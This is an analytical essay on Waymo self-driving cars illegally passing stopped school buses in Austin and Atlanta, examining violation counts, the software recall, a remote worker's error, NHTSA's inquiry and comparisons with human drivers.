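FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. Even if all 12 of Waymo's citations came from Austin, Waymo's figure omits at least seven of the district's incidents. Some of those may have happened before the August release reached the cars or had a different cause. Waymo counted only citations "related to this behavior", so its figure could be correct and still be a poor measure of how often the cars passed school buses.

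Atlanta's records suggest that the August release wasn't the only cause. Spotlight South Cobb News' *NHTSA Investigating Waymo After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports that the city's schools documented six violations between May and December 2025. Waymo says the behaviour first appeared with the August release, so any violation in May must have another explanation. Blad gives a total of nine by late January, though the district may have found some of the extra three by reviewing old video.

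The best-known Atlanta case happened on 22 September, when someone filmed a Waymo car driving round a bus while children were getting off. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* gives Waymo's explanation that the bus was blocking a driveway and that the car couldn't see the lights or the stop sign. Failing to see the signals is a different problem from wrongly deciding to get out of the bus's way. The first known event in Waymo's recall report has the same date, but the report gives no location, so a reviewer should ask whether the two are the same event.

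Waymo wrote to Austin ISD on 5 November about "certain software updates". The district's lawyer replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had happened since Waymo's letter. In one, a car passed a school bus while a student was still in the road. The lawyer concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

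The dates don't support that conclusion. Waymo began installing the fix on 5 November and finished three days after the last of the five violations, so some or all of these cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo knows which version each car was running, which would settle the question, but the district doesn't. The five violations show that Waymo reassured the district too early. Parents and bus drivers needed to know that the cars might keep passing buses for another 12 days.

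Waymo told NewsNation that its cars had "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle". The district's account of the student in the road appears to contradict this, but both could be true if the student had crossed the car's lane and was still crossing the next one. A reviewer should watch the video rather than rely on either description.

### After the fix

The known violations look different when a reviewer arranges them by software version.

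| Period | Software | Known violations |
|---|---|---|
| May to 19 August 2025 | Earlier releases | Apparently at least one in Atlanta |
| 19 August to 5 November | August release, on most cars from mid-September | 14 in Austin |
| 5 to 17 November | Fix reaching the fleet | 5 in Austin |
| 18 November to 14 January 2026 | Fix on all affected cars | 6 in Austin |

The last row combines several reports. The AI Incident Database carries a news report of a violation on 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives the dates 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Federal investigators mention another on 14 January. A reviewer should query 13 December, which was a Saturday. School Transportation News gives a total of 24 by mid-January, which fits the list of dates before the 14 January case, but Blad's later article gives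 23.

The fix may well have helped, but six violations in eight weeks isn't enough evidence to show that it did. The district counted about 1.5 violations a week before the fix, and schools were probably closed for about three of the eight weeks after it. At the old rate, the other five weeks would have produced about eight violations, and there would be roughly a one in three chance of seeing six or fewer.

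Waymo's recall report leaves out a cause of the 12 January violation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't penalise anyone, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 am, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus on East Oltorf Street. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them apparently driven by people.

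In this case, the software stopped the car correctly and sent a remote worker the right question, but the worker gave the wrong answer. To a bystander, this would have looked exactly like the defect in the recall, in which a car stops for a school bus and then sets off too soon. No change to how the car predicts other vehicles' intentions would have prevented the worker's mistake. Waymo should be able to find similar mistakes by reviewing every reply of "No" to that question, provided it keeps the workers' replies along with the video from the cars.

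NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency will assess whether Waymo's software fix was adequate and what caused the later school bus incidents. NHTSA says most of the incidents it has identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential and that opening a query doesn't mean the fix has failed.

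It is surprising that most of the incidents came after 17 November 2025, given the district's figures. If NHTSA counted all 19 of Austin's earlier incidents, it must have found at least 20 later ones, far more than the district had published by January. But it may not have counted them all, since Bot Mutiny reports that the agency's summary lists only eight citations from Austin. NHTSA could clear this up by publishing how many incidents happened before and after that date. A rough split by month would reveal nothing about Waymo's software.

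### Waymo's defence and the comparison with human drivers

Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations are a weak measure. Waymo's first known event, in September 2025, didn't lead to one. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) points out that not every school system has cameras on its buses, and schools close for much of the summer. Waymo identified the September event through its own monitoring, so it could publish the number of events it has found that way since March, including any that didn't lead to a citation.

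The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also said in a statement quoted by Blad that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country and that their performance around buses is "superior to human drivers". Human performance is a low standard here, since the state directors of pupil transportation estimate from a survey that US drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year.

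Austin's records allow a rough comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. By the time the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo's cars, it had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation. Waymo's cars therefore accounted for about one violation in 350, or 0.3 per cent. They did better than Austin's average driver only if they made up more than that share of the vehicles that encountered a stopped bus. Waymo knows how many stopped buses its cars encountered, and the district could probably estimate the number for other vehicles from its video. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses, but the recall report gives no rate for human drivers or for Waymo.

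The district's police instead compare Waymo with ticketed human drivers. Assistant Chief Pickford told FOX 7 Austin that about 98 per cent of people who received a ticket in the first semester didn't receive a second one, and told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is unfair as it stands, because most drivers meet few stopped buses in a semester, while the whole Waymo fleet counts as one repeat offender. But Pickford is right to expect more from software, because a good update should correct every car, while a ticket can correct only one driver.

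Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that, when Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That average covers all kinds of driving, not just encounters with school buses. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence. By the rule of three, 25 passes without a collision are consistent with a collision rate as high as one in eight. The true risk is surely much lower, since human drivers pass buses millions of times a year and seldom hit a child, but Waymo's record is too short to prove it.

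### What Waymo could have known

On 22 September 2025 Waymo had one event, which it connected to the release only later, so it could hardly have announced the cause that day. By the end of October it had found the cause, and NHTSA had opened an investigation. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the agency considered other similar incidents very likely, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. On 29 October the district wrote to Waymo about 12 violations and $2,100 in unpaid fines.

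Waymo's safety committee decided the next day to send out the fix early. It could also have told school districts then that its cars sometimes drove on too soon, so that bus drivers could hold children back when they saw one. Or it could have kept the cars away from school bus routes at the busiest times. Austin ISD asked for this on 20 November, and on 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to suspend its service during those hours. A pause would have meant fewer rides for Waymo and less safe drivers for some passengers, but these drawbacks seem modest for the 12 days of the installation.

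The most important omission in the recall report is the violation of 1 December. It happened two weeks after every affected car had received the fix, and the district had apparently told Reuters about it before Waymo filed. Waymo may have decided that the violation had a different cause and was outside the recall's scope, but in that case it knew of a second way its cars could pass a stopped school bus. The report also states that the update contained "other enhancements" to behaviour around buses but doesn't describe them. Their inclusion suggests that Waymo had already found other weaknesses.

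Waymo kept looking for problems. In early December it tested two cars for four hours with seven of the district's buses, and in January it told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement". It couldn't have predicted the remote worker's mistake of 12 January from the August software alone. But on 10 December it could have written that its cars might still pass a stopped school bus, that it had fixed one cause, that a car had passed a stopped bus again on 1 December, and that it was still investigating why.
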